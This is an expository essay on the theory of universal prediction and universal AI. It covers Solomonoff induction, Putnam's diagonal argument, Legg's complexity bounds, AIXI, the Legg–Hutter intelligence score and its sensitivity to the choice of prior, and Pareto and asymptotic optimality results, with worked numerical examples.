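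Putnam believed that the method scientists use escapes the argument. Scientists propose hypotheses, accept the first one that fits all the data, and move to the next when it fails. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, this method will eventually accept and keep it. Sterkenburg replies that the method relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. If the supply is counted as part of the method, the method either is uncomputable or misses some patterns, because no program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. If an outside supply is allowed, Carnap could use one too.

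### How Solomonoff's predictor escapes, and what the escape costs

The mixture of all computable predictors meets Putnam's first condition but fails the second, because it is not computable. It therefore isn't one of the predictors it outranks, just as the number 1 isn't one of the numbers below it.

Solomonoff's predictor comes closer to being a member, because some of its programs eventually stop printing. Suppose a fifth program, E, is four bits long and prints 110 and then stops. After 110, the remaining weights are 2/64 for C, 1/64 for D and 4/64 for E. The next bit is a 1 with probability 3/7 and a 0 with probability zero, and the other 4/7 is assigned to neither. Mathematicians call such an incomplete assignment of probabilities a semi-measure.

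No general method can tell a program that has stopped printing from one that is slow, so nobody can compute these weights exactly. But one can run all the programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a running total as soon as its output matches the data. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x), although nobody knows how far below M(x) it still is. A quantity that a program can approach from below like this is called semi-computable. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made this part of the theory rigorous around 1970.

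Widening the class in this way blocks Putnam's construction, which can't choose the next bit until the predictor gives a definite answer. The mixture of all semi-computable semi-measures is itself a semi-computable semi-measure, so it belongs to the class it dominates and looks like a greatest predictor.

Sterkenburg objects that a predictor has to give the probability of the next bit, which is the ratio M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x). Both parts can be approached from below, but their ratio can't. Suppose E is slow, so that at first the search has found only C and D. The estimated probability of a 1 after 110 is then 3/3. When E prints 110, the estimate drops to 3/7. If another program later prints 1101, the estimate rises again. It eventually settles, but no one can ever know that it has, or even that the latest estimate is better than the one before.

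Putnam's construction still works if we count every predictor whose estimates eventually settle down as a possible predictor, because the sequence it produces then only has to be computable in the same weak sense. Sterkenburg shows that it also works at every higher level of uncomputability, and concludes that Putnam was right. Solomonoff's predictor is greatest only if the candidates are the methods whose probabilities for whole sequences are semi-computable. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg argues that this is hardly a natural description of the possible ways to predict.

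Putnam's argument applies to any computable approximation of Solomonoff induction, which its advocates often treat as an ideal for real predictors. A real predictor has to stop calculating at some point and give a probability, and it is computable if a program determines when it stops. The ideal also gives little guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's on some suitably chosen machine.

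*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that two replies to these difficulties are incompatible. Advocates can answer the worry about the choice of machine by pointing out that Solomonoff predictors converge in the long run, and the worry about uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal predictor.

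### How complex a powerful predictor has to be

Computable predictors can be very good, though none is best. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) works out how complex such predictors have to be. Its predictors guess the next bit instead of giving a probability, and they have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors on it, even if nobody can tell when that has happened.

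A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a billion random bits and continues with 0s forever. But Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant that doesn't depend on n.

The proof builds on Putnam's construction. A program that contains the predictor can print the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, since reversing a bit takes very little code. If the predictor's complexity were much less than n, the sequence's complexity would also be below n, and the predictor would fail on a sequence it was supposed to learn.

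Predictors of about this complexity exist. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. A predictor with h written into it can run all the programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits to predict the next one, and then follow the first that agrees with the data. As the data grow, only the h programs that print forever can print enough bits, so the predictor eventually rules out the wrong sequences and follows the right one. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor adds a fixed amount. Finding h is difficult because no general method can determine which programs print forever.

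Legg also proved that in any consistent formal system rich enough to express the claim, there is a limit on n beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Otherwise, a short program could search through proofs until it found one, then output the predictor. The program would need only the rules of the system and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. For large n, it would be shorter than the predictor's complexity of about n, which is impossible because complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable systems and reference machines.

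These results depend on sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that fits to predict the next bit. The predictor can learn any sequence that a physical process could produce at a reasonable speed, so a predictor of practical sequences need not be complex. But with 100 bits of data, Legg's predictor would run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, to predict a single bit.

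Legg extends his conclusions to agents. An agent that learns from rewards has to predict which actions will bring them, so a very powerful computable agent must also be complex.

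## The best possible agent: AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

Solomonoff's predictor can't affect the sequence it predicts. An agent's actions change both what it observes next and the reward it receives, so it needs to plan as well as predict. AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning, and Hutter defines it in one line.

### AIXI in one line

An observation and the reward that comes with it form a percept. In round k of a life that lasts m rounds, AIXI takes the action

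aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. Each q is a possible environment, in the form of a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. The last sum gives a weight to one complete course of events, from the first round to the last. It adds up 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all the programs that would print exactly those percepts in response to those actions. A program that contradicts what the agent has already seen contributes nothing, so AIXI learns as Solomonoff's predictor does, by deleting programs.
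2. The square bracket is the total reward that the agent would collect from now until the end of its life.
3. Each Σ over percepts averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action at that point. The two alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose its next action.
4. The arg max at the front returns the action that achieves the highest average.

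The programs are deterministic, but they can still represent chance. An environment that tosses ten fair coins is equivalent to 1,024 equally weighted programs, each with a different sequence of results written into it.

Suppose there are only two programs and the agent has two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The right lever always gives 0 under program P, which is two bits long, and always gives 1 under program Q, which is three bits long. P has weight 1/4 and Q has weight 1/8, so the right lever has a one in three chance of being better.

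If the agent lives for one round, it should pull the left lever, which pays 0.6 against an average of 0.33. If it lives for four rounds, pulling the left lever every time earns 2.4. Pulling the right lever first earns 4 under Q, because the agent sees the reward and stays with that lever. Under P it earns 1.8, because the agent goes back to the left lever for the last three rounds. The average is

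1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1.8 = 2.53

so AIXI tries the right lever. The formula contains no bonus for curiosity. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI explores only when it expects the information to bring in more reward later, and it stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

The real calculation is far larger. With only two possible actions and two possible percepts per round, 50 rounds can unfold in about 10³⁰ ways, and AIXI has to weigh infinitely many programs. Hutter therefore describes AIXI more as a theory or formal definition than as an algorithm.

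### The Legg–Hutter score

The Legg–Hutter score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the policy's value in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits.

An environment's weight depends on how complex it is, not on how hard it is to do well in. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment full of intricate relationships that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It is very complex, but an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. Such an environment raises every policy's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

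Legg and Hutter compare several agents to show that the score ranks them sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A random agent also scores low. An agent that keeps a table of which action has been best rewarded after each observation, and takes that action nine times in ten, scores higher than both. An agent that keeps statistics on the last two rounds scores higher still, since it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions is rewarded.

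All these agents fail in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round k earns a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing in round k earns nothing, but the agent slides down in the next round and earns 2^(−k−1). An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that alternates between climbing and sliding earns 1/3. An agent must consider its next two rewards to choose climbing deliberately, and one that does so ranks higher still.

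These comparisons are plausible arguments, not proofs. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the weaker one's behaviour and penalises the stronger one's, so the ranking holds only if such environments have little total weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that establishing which of two more complex agents scores higher is usually difficult. They also don't know where a person would rank, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

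### Why AIXI has the highest score

Let w(ν) be the weight of environment ν, and let ξ be the mixture of all the environments in those proportions. The proof that AIXI has the highest score takes two lines:

Υ(π) = Σ(ν) w(ν) × V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

V(AIXI, ξ) = max(π) V(π, ξ)

In the first line, the weights can be read as the chances in a secret lottery that picks the agent's environment. The agent's average total reward is then the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments. The lottery and the environment it picks also form one larger environment, ξ, so this sum is the agent's value in ξ. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the remaining chance counts as a reward of 0.) The second line is true by definition because Leike and Hutter define AIXI as a policy that is optimal in ξ.

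The score and the agent must use the same environments, weights and treatment of delayed rewards. The published versions differ on these points. Hutter's one-line formula adds up rewards until round m, Legg and Hutter's 2007 score includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and Leike and Hutter use discounting and also include environments that might stop sending percepts. Each choice gives a slightly different score, and a different version of AIXI maximizes each one.

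The second line also assumes that a best policy exists. Consider a game in which the agent can press a button once, and pressing it in round n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n. Waiting one more round always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is best. The total reward never exceeds 1, so this game satisfies the condition that Legg and Hutter set in 2007. That condition therefore doesn't guarantee a best policy in every environment. Discounting solves the problem. With γ = 0.95, the best time to press is round 5.

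*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents whose utility is something other than a sum of rewards, and shows that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. The utility function in the button game without discounting is not continuous, because after a thousand rounds without a press the agent could still end up with a reward of almost 1 or with nothing. So for some goals there may be no best agent, even with unlimited computation.

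The proof is short partly because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

### A top-ranked policy that loses in most environments

An agent can have the highest average score without getting the best result in every environment. Suppose there are three environments, and in each one the agent's first action, L or R, permanently fixes its value.

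| | Weight | Value of L | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Environment 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Environment 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.375 |

AIXI chooses L and gets nothing in two environments out of three. An agent that knew its environment in advance would score 0.875, but no policy can reach that score, because it must choose its first action before seeing any evidence. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, even though AIXI doesn't earn the most in every environment.

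Most of the loss occurs because the action is irreversible. If the agent could switch after seeing its first reward, a wrong guess would affect only the first round, which accounts for 5% of the total value when γ is 0.95. Starting with L would then score about 0.856 and starting with R 0.850, both close to 0.875.

The choice of L also depends on the weights. If the three environments had equal weights, R would win by 2/3 to 1/3. Changing the reference machine can alter the weights. Legg and Hutter defend their weights with Occam's razor, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects it as a motivation for their definition.

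AIXI can outrank other agents only because some environments count for more than others. Legg and Hutter report Edmonds's objection that Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods do equally well on a uniform average over all problems. In the example, L and R could each be worth 0 or 1, which makes four possible environments. With equal weights on all four, L and R both score 1/2. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to them because their weights are not uniform.

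### The limits of the scale, and ties at the top

No policy scores exactly 0 or 1. Leike and Hutter point out that the computable environments include a "heaven", which gives a reward of 1 forever, and a "hell", which gives a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does. Heaven therefore keeps every policy's score above 0, and hell keeps it below 1. If the shortest program for each were ten bits long, every score would lie between 1/1,024 and 1,023/1,024.

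AIXI's score is the highest in this range. The lowest is that of an agent that minimises its expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister". They note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. An agent has to predict and plan as well as AIXI does to avoid reward so consistently, so a low score is not always a sign of low ability. An agent that chooses at random falls in between, and with a suitably symmetric prior it scores exactly 1/2.

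Several policies can share the top score. With the two levers and a life of three rounds, always pulling the left one earns 1.8, and trying the right one first also earns 1.8 on average, so the formula doesn't settle which to pull. Leike and Hutter state that AIXI's definition is not unique, since an agent may break such ties in any way, though Hutter calls AIXI "essentially uniquely defined".

When two actions tie, AIXI's results in individual environments can depend heavily on which one it chooses. Suppose the three-environment example also had environments 4, 5, 6 and so on, with weights 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and so on, all paying 1 for R and 0 for L. The weights in favour of R would then add up to exactly 0.5, so L and R would tie. A version of AIXI that chose L would succeed in one environment and fail in infinitely many, while a version that chose R would fail only in that one.

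Some policies that don't fit the definition of AIXI also get the top score. AIXI has to act optimally after every history, including those that its own choices rule out. A policy that opens with L, as AIXI does in the original example, but would act foolishly if it had opened with R gets the same score, because it never reaches the histories in which it would act foolishly. AIXI is therefore a greatest agent by this measure, but never the only one if policies count as different whenever they differ after some history.

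### Computable policies close to the top

The less the later rewards matter, the closer a table of AIXI's first k moves comes to AIXI's score. With geometric discounting, rewards after round k carry a share γᵏ of the total weight. If γ is 0.95 and the table covers 90 rounds, the policy's score is within 0.01 of AIXI's, however badly it plays afterwards. Covering another 45 rounds would reduce the possible difference to about 0.001.

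The table has to cover every series of percepts the agent might receive. Even if each percept were a single bit, a table for 90 rounds would need about 1.2 × 10²⁷ entries. The table would still be finite, and a program can look up an entry in any finite table.

The same method works for any policy, so computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any policy's score. If rewards never stop counting, no computable policy equals AIXI's score, because AIXI's optimal policies are uncomputable whichever universal machine serves as the reference, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves. If the lifetime is fixed, a finite table achieves the maximum score. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) therefore treats the lifetime as an input and analyzes how hard it is to compute the best policy for any given lifetime.

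Tables do well on the score because it measures only the value a policy can expect at the start of its life. *On the Computability of AIXI* also defines a stricter standard of closeness to the optimum. A policy is ε-optimal if, after every possible history, its expected future value is less than ε below the best possible. A table of AIXI's first 90 moves may fail this test in round 91, because its expected value from then on could be far below the best possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that on one specially constructed reference machine, no computable policy comes within 1/9 of AIXI by this standard.

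### Whether a table of moves is intelligent

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a convincing typed conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone, yet it seems to have no intelligence. The Legg–Hutter score faces the same difficulty, because a table of AIXI's moves would score as high as AIXI.

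Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how an agent produces its actions. If it succeeds in a huge range of environments, it has the ability they set out to define, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Their definition all but requires this answer, because the candidates are policies, and a table and a planner that always choose the same actions count as one policy.

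Other definitions exclude the table. Wang's 2019 definition, which appears in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), describes intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings with too little knowledge and too few resources. A machine with room for 10²⁷ prepared answers is not short of resources. Wang's definition would also exclude AIXI, the proposed greatest mind that the table imitates, because AIXI has unlimited computation.

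Legg and Hutter leave resource limits out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that the condition is superfluous if everything in the world has limited resources anyway, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also say that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. The rat example is a good reason not to give extra credit for efficiency, but it doesn't show that a system that works nothing out is intelligent.

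One could call the table intelligent because it responds well to events that nobody could have foreseen. In any one life it uses only 90 of its entries, but the others would have been right if events had gone differently. The objection is that something else did the thinking, since someone filling in the entries would have to know what AIXI would do after each history, and the table can't add entries itself. It learns nothing from round 91 onwards, and an observer who kept watching would soon notice. This hardly affects the score, because at γ = 0.95 everything after round 90 counts for less than 1%. With a γ closer to 1, the failure would show in this table's score, but a longer table could then score just as well.

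### AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum

Genewein and colleagues, in their 2026 report for Google DeepMind, place human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum of Legg–Hutter intelligence, with AIXI as its endpoint. They add that AIXI is uncomputable, so real systems can only approach it. Some algorithms are guaranteed to get closer as they receive more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of it to make steady gains in intelligence.

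AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but it is less clear whether the scores below it form a continuum. Leike and Hutter construct a mixture in which one environment has a weight of 0.999, and the agent's first action there leads irreversibly to heaven or hell. Every policy therefore scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that action. This result assumes that policies are deterministic. If agents may choose at random, as Legg and Hutter allow, the gap closes. An agent that takes the right first action with probability 1/2 scores about 0.5, but only because the score averages over two extreme outcomes.

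Genewein and colleagues argue that AIXI should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure rather than with the trained model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. Both should be judged by their average performance over a lifetime of learning. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

Without any data, AIXI knows almost nothing about the world. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI, which would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch. Unless it had a teacher at first, it would run out of battery.

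The three-environment example shows how much an agent's earlier data can matter. An agent trained in environment 2 will open with R and beat an untrained AIXI there. But if AIXI first received data that ruled out environment 1, it would give weight only to environments 2 and 3, and would open with R too.

Genewein and colleagues accept that, even with the same data, a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. As the set broadens towards all computable tasks, AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually. They also mention the option of strictly limiting the tasks to those of human interest, which would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. An agent designed for the tasks that people care about could therefore outperform AIXI on all of them and still have a lower Legg–Hutter score.

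## Why the best agent depends on the choice of prior

In the three-environment example, where L succeeds only in environment 1 and R in the other two, L scored 0.5 and R scored 0.375. If environments 1 and 2 swap their weights of 0.5 and 0.25, L scores 0.25 and R scores 0.625. The policies and environments are unchanged, but an agent that chose L because it was best under the old weights now has the lower score.

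Changing the reference machine is enough to cause this exchange. On the new machine, the program for environment 1 only has to be one bit longer and the program for environment 2 one bit shorter. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how far such a change can go. He constructed a universal machine on which a single environment of his choice determines almost the whole Legg–Hutter score:

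1. The one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, which therefore has a weight of 1/2.
2. Any program that begins with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, runs forever without producing anything.
3. If a program begins with n + 1 zeros, the machine skips them and runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would.

Every environment can still run on this machine, but all except the chosen one need programs at least n + 1 bits long, and their combined weight is less than 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 10, that is less than 0.001. If the chosen environment is chess, a program that wins every game scores at least 0.5, while an agent that always loses at chess scores less than 0.001, even if it is excellent at everything else. By contrast, Legg and Hutter had placed the chess computer Deep Blue near the bottom of their scale.

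### A prior that makes all policies equal

Leike and Hutter constructed two universal priors that have worse effects on AIXI. The indifference prior applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of m rounds. Suppose the only actions are 0 and 1. On Leike and Hutter's machine, every program begins with a key of m bits. If the first bit is 1, the machine flips the agent's first action before passing it to the environment, and if the bit is 0, it passes the action on unchanged. The second bit determines whether the second action is flipped, and so on. All the keys have the same length, so they are equally probable.

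Suppose an agent acts for two rounds in an environment that pays 1 each time it receives action 1. The key is 00, 01, 10 or 11, and a 1 in the key flips the agent's action in that round before the environment receives it. An agent that plays 1 twice earns 2, 1, 1 or 0 for those keys, and an agent that plays 0 twice earns 0, 1, 1 or 2. Both average 1 over the four keys. Learning doesn't help, because the first reward reveals the first bit of the key but nothing about the second.

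The same thing happens in every environment, so all policies have the same score and are all optimal. AIXI's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. For an agent that lives for 1,000 rounds, even the simplest environment would need a program of more than 1,000 bits. The machine also has to match the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m rounds, its later actions reach the environment unchanged, and policies can differ again.

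### A prior that the agent never tests

The dogmatic prior can also make an AIXI agent with an unlimited lifetime follow almost any computable policy, however foolish. Let π be the policy, and let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Leike and Hutter define a new environment, ν, which behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever after.

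They then choose a small number ε and mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every computable environment has a positive weight in ξ and therefore in ξ′, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. If ε is 0.01, ν has a hundred times the weight of ξ, and the agent starts out about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell.

Evidence could correct this belief only if ν and ξ predicted different things. After a history h, the odds between them are

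(½ × ν(h)) ÷ ((ε/2) × ξ(h))

where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities that they give to the observations and rewards in h. While the agent obeys π, ν copies ξ, so ν(h) = ξ(h) and the odds remain 1 to ε. A million rounds of obedience leave the agent exactly as afraid of hell as it was at the start.

One act of disobedience could settle the question, but the agent never considers it worthwhile. If it departs from π, it expects nothing from ν and at most 1 from ξ, so the value of departing is at most

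ε ÷ (1 + ε)

which is about 0.0099 when ε is 0.01. If it obeys, ν and ξ promise the same rewards. Obedience is therefore the only optimal choice whenever the agent expects it to be worth more than 0.01.

Suppose that π always pulls the left lever, which pays 0.02 a round, and that the right lever would pay 0.9. AIXI with this prior pulls the left lever for as long as it expects the 0.02 to continue. Even if ξ assigned probability 1 to the right lever paying 0.9, the 99% chance of hell would reduce the value of pulling it to less than 0.01.

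A smaller ε can make AIXI follow a policy π with even lower expected reward. After any history, some environment with positive weight turns into heaven, so ξ always gives π some chance of reward. There are only finitely many histories of up to k rounds, so ε can be set below the value of π after every one of them. AIXI then follows π for at least k rounds, and if k is large enough, discounting makes the remaining rewards almost worthless.

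This has consequences in both directions:

- Some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum. Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any score, including the lowest, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow one of the worst of them.
- Any computable policy can score close to the maximum if the measure uses the right prior. Leike and Hutter's example is a policy of doing nothing.
- A given version of AIXI can score almost 0 under another prior. One can put nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most ε, while every policy that opens differently scores at least 1 − ε.

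If the agent's lifetime is fixed, then for any policy there is a universal prior that makes that policy the only optimal one, apart from what it would do after histories it never reaches. AIXI's top rank therefore depends on AIXI using the same prior as the intelligence measure.

### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

Changing the reference machine also changes Solomonoff's predictor, but the extra loss is bounded. If a predictor's mixture gives the original Solomonoff mixture a weight of only 0.005, as ξ′ gives to ξ when ε is 0.01, then by dominance its total loss on any sequence exceeds the original predictor's by at most log₂(1/0.005), or about 7.6 bits. But an agent whose mixture gives ξ the same weight can lose almost all its reward for the rest of its life.

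A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it predicted it correctly, so a bad hypothesis keeps losing weight. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but it doesn't generally learn the value of actions it avoids. In the lever example, it predicts the results of the left lever very well, but it never pulls the right lever and so never corrects its mistake.

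A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly even on a prediction task, if the agent is rewarded for its answers. Suppose that the reward is 1 for each bit it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise, and that π is right about every third bit and wrong about the others. The prior can make AIXI follow π, with an average reward of 1/3, although random guesses would average 1/2. AIXI may know what the next bit will be and still give the wrong answer, because it expects too little reward after giving the right one. The prior doesn't have this effect on an agent that considers only the next reward. Whenever such an agent knows that π is about to guess wrongly, it expects no reward for following π, so it loses nothing by deviating.

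Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. Early rewards count for more, so the agent has to start exploiting what it believes before it has had time to explore, and the biases in its prior persist. The problem disappears in some narrower classes of environment. If the agent can always see the environment's state and return to any earlier one, no mistake is permanent. The value it achieves then converges on the best possible, provided it looks further and further ahead as it ages.

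### Comparing policies without weights

One response is to drop the weights and compare policies environment by environment. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class of environments includes all computable ones.

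Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a rival policy, σ, does at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then act differently at some point that affects their rewards. Let h be the history that leads to the first such difference. Now construct an environment that works as follows:

1. It produces the observations and rewards in h, whatever the agent does.
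2. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action that π would take.
3. It gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent takes any other action.

Both policies earn the same amount during h. After that, π earns the maximum and σ earns nothing, so σ does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action.

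Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" for π. The rival also has a buddy environment, in which π does worse. So if two policies ever act differently in a way that can affect their rewards, neither ranks above the other. Every policy is therefore maximal but not greatest, and doing nothing forever is Pareto optimal, as AIXI is. Restricting the class to environments with a finite number of states doesn't change this, since buddy environments need only finitely many.

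*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* describes the usual way to choose under uncertainty, which has two steps. The first is to discard every action that some other action matches in all possible circumstances and beats in at least one. By Leike and Hutter's theorem, this discards no policies at all. The second is to choose among whatever remains. Averaging under a prior, as the Legg–Hutter score does, is one way to do this, but there are two well-known methods that need no prior:

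- Maximin picks the option with the best worst case.
- Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice that one could have made in each environment, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Neither method separates L from R in the three-environment example, because both options have a worst case of 0 and a largest shortfall of 1. If the agent may choose at random, tossing a fair coin is optimal under both methods and has an expected value of 1/2 in every environment. Over all computable environments, maximin ranks all policies equally, because they all get 0 in hell.

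In decision theory, none of these methods counts as more intelligent than the others. The paper quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that situations where a best decision rule exists are "rare and uninteresting".

### Policies that do well eventually

Other standards use no weights over environments and require only that an agent eventually act as well as possible, whatever mistakes it makes early on. After each history, one can compare the agent's expected future reward with the most that any policy could expect from that point on. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between them shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all rounds so far shrinks to zero, which allows occasional lapses as long as they become rare.

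Leike and Hutter report a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau proved that AIXI isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal, but Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent similar to AIXI with extra exploration phases, is weakly asymptotically optimal on any universal machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no nontrivial optimality property left that is independent of the prior.

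Weak asymptotic optimality is a strange standard for intelligence, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap. Suppose an agent could get a reward of 0.9 each round but enters a trap where every action gives 0.1 forever. Inside the trap, the best possible policy also gets 0.1, so the gap between them is zero from then on and the agent meets the standard. BayesExp also has to explore so much that it takes actions it calculates are very likely to be dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. A more cautious agent might get far more reward over its lifetime without meeting the standard.

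*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The value the agent achieves converges to the optimum. If the environment also allows the agent to recover from its mistakes, the average reward it loses per round, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero. This guarantee is more meaningful, but it excludes environments with traps.

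Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, came closer to the strong standard. For each available action, their agent, AIQI, predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H rounds, without building a model of its environment or planning ahead. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability τ it chooses an action at random. It can't check a prediction until H rounds have passed, so it rotates through several predictors, each of which receives the results of its earlier predictions before its next turn.

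Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above zero, some setting of AIQI's parameters eventually keeps the gap within ε of zero. At γ = 0.95, for example, a gap of at most 0.1 requires a τ of at most 0.0005, or one random choice in 2,000 rounds, and an H of about 149. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which Kim and Lee state only for deterministic policies. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee a gap below 1/4 in the long run.

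The proof assumes what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct probabilities for its own future rewards. The correct hypothesis must have a positive weight, but the exact weights don't matter. AIQI's future rewards depend on its actions, which depend on its hypotheses, so the assumption is partly about AIQI itself. Kim and Lee show that the assumption can hold if AIQI has access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device.

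AIQI may fail to become optimal when it has to learn from a record of someone else's actions. It learns how valuable each action was for the person who made the record, and that person may have chosen poorly afterwards. AIXI doesn't share this weakness, since Hutter proved that it eventually becomes optimal by learning from such a record if any policy can.

AIQI can also meet its standard by falling into a trap. Suppose one of two levers leads to hell and is always available. With τ at 0.0005, AIQI will pull it by chance after about 4,000 rounds on average. No policy can earn anything after that, so the gap between AIQI and the best policy is zero. The theorem also sets no deadline for good behaviour, and infinitely many agents satisfy it. They might differ greatly in how much they earn along the way.

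### No free lunch

Hibbard proved a version of Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem for agents. His environments are machines with n internal states, where n is fixed or lies within a fixed range, and all machines with the same number of states have equal weight. No machine can return to a state it has left, and the interaction ends before the machine runs out of states. Under these conditions, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

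The proof pairs up the environments. For every environment that gives a reward of 0 for a particular action in a particular state, there is another that gives a reward of 1 there and is otherwise identical. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state. It can't have been there before, so it has no evidence of which environment it is in. At each step, therefore, half of the environments give a reward of 1, whatever the agent does.

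Hibbard concedes that the ban on repeated states looks artificial, but argues that the physical universe satisfies it, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the whole universe from returning to an earlier state. People can still learn from experience because similar situations tend to have similar results. A useful measure must therefore give more weight to environments where the past helps predict the future.

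Leike and Hutter's indifference prior is a universal prior, yet it gives every policy exactly the same score over a fixed lifetime. Legg and Hutter's reply to no-free-lunch theorems, that their weights aren't uniform, therefore doesn't work against it. Hibbard had wanted to build a universal machine on which all agents score almost the same. He saw how to do it if the measure counted every program separately, but Legg and Hutter's measure counts environments that behave identically as one. The indifference prior avoids this obstacle because it adds up the weights of separate programs.

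### The search for a natural machine

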